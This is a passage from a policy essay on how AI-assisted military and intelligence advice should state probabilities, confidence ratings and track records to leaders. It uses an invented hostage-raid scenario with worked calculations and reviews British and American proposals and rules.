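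The former analyst who proposed a four-category scale, also in The Cipher Brief, doubts that any person or language model can forecast human behavior that finely. This is a good reason to round numbers, but not to drop them. If the 70 percent could be 65 to 75 and the 80 percent could be 75 to 85, the raid's chance of success is between 49 and 64 percent, and "about 55 percent" is a fair summary. A more serious problem is that a number alone doesn't show whether it comes from drone footage or guesswork.

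Putting the official range next to each probability word helps readers who don't know the scale. The range in "likely (55–80 percent)" only defines "likely", but it looks like a margin of error, as if the analysts could not narrow their estimate further. They might all have said 70 percent. It would be clearer to give their actual estimates, such as "70 percent, with individual estimates from 65 to 75".

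A separate rating of analytic confidence can show the leader that the evidence is thin, but National Intelligence University researchers found that senior readers had trouble understanding these ratings. AI adds to the difficulty because a model's output may read "85 percent confident" for a judgment that analysts rate "low confidence". A sentence explaining the weakness, for example that a reported location depends on one informant, gives the leader the useful part of the rating without the word "confidence".

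A track record lets a leader judge a system without understanding how it works, much as they might judge a general by past forecasts. The main objection is that similar past cases may not exist. *All-Source Intelligence Analysts as Confident Consumers of AI-Enabled Outputs* (2026) points out that many intelligence questions concern events that have no precedent or are so tied to one time and place that they are practically unique. Someone also has to decide which past cases count as similar, and a developer may be tempted to pick those where the system did well.

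The number of cases matters too. If estimates came true 70 percent of the time in 20 cases, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent. With 240 cases, the range narrows to about 64 to 76 percent. A record should therefore include the number and type of cases, and the advice should make clear when there is no relevant record.

AI military advice should give numerical probabilities first, because a leader considering a raid can't work out its chance of success without them. It should then explain, in one sentence each, what the probabilities are based on and how accurate the system has been in the past. This would cover most of what the numbers alone leave out.

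### The Turing Institute's single rating

Hughes and colleagues, who ran the British exercise for the Alan Turing Institute, made the most detailed proposals for presenting AI-derived intelligence to leaders. They wanted to keep reports simple. One person they interviewed thought a report had "gone wrong" if it took any skill to read. They cited evidence given to the UK's Covid inquiry that Boris Johnson had struggled with statistics and graphs as prime minister.

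Their method reduces the technical detail in four steps:

1. Analysts receive detailed measures of the AI model, such as its error rates and the origin of its training data.
2. They reduce these to two measures, the model's accuracy and its historic consistency.
3. They combine the two into one rating of "statistical confidence" in the model's output.
4. They take this rating into account when they choose a term from the Probability Yardstick and write the statement of analytical confidence.

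Leaders would still read the same kind of report, and an analyst would have weighed the AI output against other evidence. This is an advantage over giving a minister a page of error rates. But Hughes and colleagues offer no formula for combining accuracy and consistency, so two analysts could rate the same model differently.

The single rating can also hide serious faults. Suppose a program checks 1,000 buildings, 10 of which hold hostages, and answers "no hostages" every time. It would be 99 percent accurate and perfectly consistent, but its recall, one of the detailed measures, would be zero, because recall is the share of hostage sites that the program finds. An alert analyst would notice this, but a colleague who received only the final rating would not.

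Two models can also earn the same rating for different reasons. One might be right 75 percent of the time everywhere, while another might average 85 percent but fall to 60 percent in mountainous areas. If an analyst rates both "moderate", a leader considering a raid in the mountains won't know to ask about the terrain.

The two measures also leave out calibration, which should be a third because analysts need it to correct a model that overstates its confidence. "Statistical confidence" is also a poor choice of name for the rating, because it adds another meaning to "confidence", which already has too many.

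### Layers, briefings and accreditation

Hughes and colleagues also recommend a layered approach, which would restore some of the lost detail. They propose a main report that anyone can understand, with technical information, perhaps in an annex, for those with more expertise who ask for it. In their exercise, officials with technical knowledge led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant admitted knowing too little about AI to feel able to decide.

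When a report is layered, the people who most need a warning may not know to ask for it, so any fact that could reverse the decision belongs in the main report. If the model performs badly in mountains and the compound is in the mountains, the leader should not have to find this in an annex.

A Cipher Brief article on reforming analytic standards warns that very high-quality visuals can suggest more certainty than the intelligence supports. It recommends showing uncertainty through interactive overlays and pop-ups. A sharp satellite image with a red box around a compound will make it look certain that hostages are there, even if the chance is only 70 percent. That figure should be on the image itself, so that a leader sees it without opening a pop-up.

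Hughes and colleagues recommend short, optional expert briefings just before decisions that depend heavily on AI. The briefers would explain the system's limitations and give leaders a chance to consider the confidence ratings. They expect that leaders may eventually become comfortable enough with AI to stop needing these briefings. The system's record on the type of question at hand would be a better guide to when to stop them than comfort, because a leader can get used to a system that is often wrong.

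Their last major proposal is an accreditation program with two levels. A national program would check that AI systems meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that their known biases are documented. Each agency would then test whether a system suits a specific problem, and the national program would accredit the agency's testing process. The second level is essential because a system that translates intercepted calls well may be bad at forecasting what the callers will do.

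Accreditation would also need an expiry date. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models performed worse over time in 91 percent of cases, as new data increasingly differed from their training data.

They asked the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), the British office that sets standards for analysts, to write guidance on this, including standard wording for AI-related uncertainty and a rule for when to tell leaders that AI was involved. PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023) came out a year before the request. No public British guidance of the kind they requested has come to light since, although the government may have issued some internally.

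### Marking what AI contributed

The June 2026 CIA journal article that warned about the authoritative tone of AI-generated assessments also recommended that intelligence products separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts analysts used. It called for audit logs, reviews when AI-derived judgments lead to mistakes, and the use of several models alongside human judgment so that analysts don't all reach the same answer.

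Hughes and colleagues thought that leaders needed less detail. Their participants generally agreed that most final reports could simply state that AI had been used, and that minor uses might not need a mention. One concern was that describing a tool in detail could lead readers to give it more weight.

ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive signed in January, requires American intelligence agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark. Agencies can omit the notice for operational or security reasons. The rule does not apply to free public AI tools that agencies use lawfully, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

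It may be impossible to mark every finding that AI helped to produce. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, points out that analysts may not know when AI contributed to the findings they rely on. Even if every such finding were marked, a leader would still need a probability.

A leader therefore needs both marking and calibrated numbers, because they provide different information. The most useful mark would show which important estimates came from AI. In the hostage case, the leader should know if a model produced the 70 percent estimate and military planners produced the 80 percent one, because different people can answer questions about each. The prompts can go in an annex so that another analyst can repeat the query.

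### American rules and proposals

The 2025 directive also requires agencies to design AI so that staff can follow the analytic standards "when relevant". Analysts who use a model must therefore still express uncertainty properly, but the directive adds no rule on how to present the model's own figures. It also requires regular audits and a central registry of AI models. The registry could hold each model's calibration record.

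More standards may follow. Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was preparing a policy framework and standards, mainly to speed up the adoption of AI for cybersecurity and other tools.

The Pentagon's rules have a larger gap. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for a commander. They describe how such software might present a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of civilian harm. They recommend making a specific person accountable for each engagement, keeping readable records of the system's reasoning and testing systems more thoroughly. But they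 do not say what the confidence level should mean.

President Trump has ordered an update to the directive, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Members of Congress have also proposed rules. The *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would require certain weapon systems to give operators timely feedback on "the quality and sufficiency of the data inputs relied upon". Such feedback is close to analytic confidence and might have helped with outdated maps like those in the Minab case. But the requirement applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, so it probably wouldn't cover a separate program that advises a president.

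Another June bill, the U.S. Senate's *Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness WARP Act* (2026), calls for a review of the conditions under which users' reliance on AI may lead to "miscalibrated confidence in system outputs". In late October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include safeguards in the defense bill for fiscal year 2027.

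No American rule seems to require an AI planning tool to give calibrated probabilities or show its record yet. Existing rules and proposals mostly address who is responsible, whether AI was involved and how to test systems. An advisory system could satisfy them all and still label its advice to a president "Confidence: high" without giving a probability or showing its record.

### Who should set the final rating

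A model, an analyst or an independent tester could decide what probability or confidence rating a leader sees.

A model can rate every claim within seconds, including thousands that no analyst has time to check. But models often overstate their confidence. The Cipher Brief's article on calibrated numbers adds that a model's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. The article therefore proposes using AI to handle large amounts of data and leaving the judgment to human analysts.

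McMahon also proposes that the American analytic standards require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence. ODNI's AI directive likewise keeps staff responsible for analysis based on AI. An analyst can weigh evidence the model didn't have, such as a phone call an hour ago, and a leader can ask the analyst questions.

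But analysts can be overconfident too, and their superiors can pressure them. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) describes how firings and lost security clearances are teaching American intelligence officers to stay silent. An analyst who fears for their job might adopt a model's high figure because it supports the president's plan, or raise a low figure that doesn't.

The model's answer can also influence the analyst's. Hughes and colleagues warn of anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. The former analyst in The Cipher Brief suggests asking a model for a probability and comparing it with the analysts' findings. For example, the analyst asked ChatGPT about the chances of a peace deal between Russia and Ukraine and got "Possible (30–50%)". This is a good exercise if the analysts write down their own estimates first, because their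 agreement with the model means much less if they have already seen its figure.

An independent tester has no stake in a raid and can measure how often a system's past estimates came true. Under the US defense act for fiscal year 2026, a new Pentagon team will develop a standard framework for assessing AI models, and it could take on part of this work. But a tester works from past cases and cannot account for new events, such as an informant's arrest that morning.

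Testing the model alone may also measure the wrong thing. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that the military should look beyond a model's reliability to how well people and machines work together. For advice to leaders, this would mean scoring both the model's estimates and the final estimates analysts give after using it.

The work should probably be divided among the model, the tester and the analyst. Suppose the model puts the chance that the hostages are in the compound at 85 percent. The tester reports that the model's 85 percent estimates on similar questions came true 70 percent of the time. The analyst starts from 70 percent, considers any evidence the model lacked, and signs the final figure. The analyst may depart from 70 percent but should have to explain why, and the model's original estimate should stay on file. Political pressure could still distort the final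 figure, but the record would show how far it had moved and the reason given.

### The hostage advice, rewritten

The original message read, "We recommend the raid. It will likely succeed. Confidence: high." A better version could look like this, again with invented figures:

> We recommend waiting for tonight's drone flight, then raiding the compound if the flight supports the location and continuing to negotiate if it does not. A raid now has about a 55 percent chance of freeing the hostages, based on a 70 percent chance that they are in the compound and an 80 percent chance that a raid frees them if they are. Talks have about a 40 percent chance. The location estimate comes from an AI system and depends mainly on one informant. The system originally gave 85 percent, but its past 85 percent estimates of whether a person was at a site came true in 168 of 240 cases, so we use 70. Two analysts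 who had not seen the system's estimate said 65 and 75 percent. Military planners estimated the raid's chances, and our negotiators estimated the chances for talks. The drone flight is equally likely to raise the location estimate to 90 percent or lower it to 50, and there is a 10 percent chance that the captors move the hostages first. The AI system has no record on hostage rescues, and we have no record for the other estimates.

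This takes about a minute and a half to read aloud. It never uses the word "confidence", and it gives different advice from the original message, although 56 percent still counts as "likely" on the American scale.

The reason to wait is that the drone flight could change the decision. If it raises the location estimate to 90 percent, the raid's chance of success becomes 0.90 × 0.80, or 72 percent. If it lowers the estimate to 50 percent, the chance of success falls to 40 percent. That is no better than talks, and a failed raid would do added harm.

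On the earlier scale, from 0 for losing all the hostages to 1 for saving them all, and with $c$ again as the further harm of a failed raid, a raid now is worth $0.56 - 0.44c$, and talks are worth 0.40. If the captors move the hostages, assume that the leader finds out and can still negotiate. Unless $c$ is above about 1.1, waiting is then worth

$$0.9\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(0.72 - 0.28c) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.40)\right] + 0.1(0.40) = 0.544 - 0.126c.$$

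| Further harm of a failed raid ($c$) | Raid now | Talks only | Wait for the drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| 1.0 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Waiting is the best choice in all three rows, so leaders who disagree strongly about how bad failure would be could accept the same advice. For a leader who cares very little about further harm, though, raiding now is almost as good. No one could make these comparisons from the words "likely" and "very likely" alone.

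CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* gives "What will the enemy do?" as an example of a question whose uncertainty nobody can fully eliminate. The 10 percent chance that the captors move the hostages is an estimate of this kind, but the advice doesn't depend on its being exact. With $c$ at 0.5, waiting is better than both alternatives however likely the captors are to move the hostages, as long as the leader can still negotiate afterwards. With $c$ at 0.1, raiding now would be better if that chance were above about 20 percent.

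The 40 percent estimate for talks deserves more scrutiny, because no track record supports it and the choice depends heavily on it. If talks had a 75 percent chance of freeing the hostages, the leader should keep negotiating whatever the drone found. A leader with time for only one question could ask the negotiators how they arrived at 40 percent.
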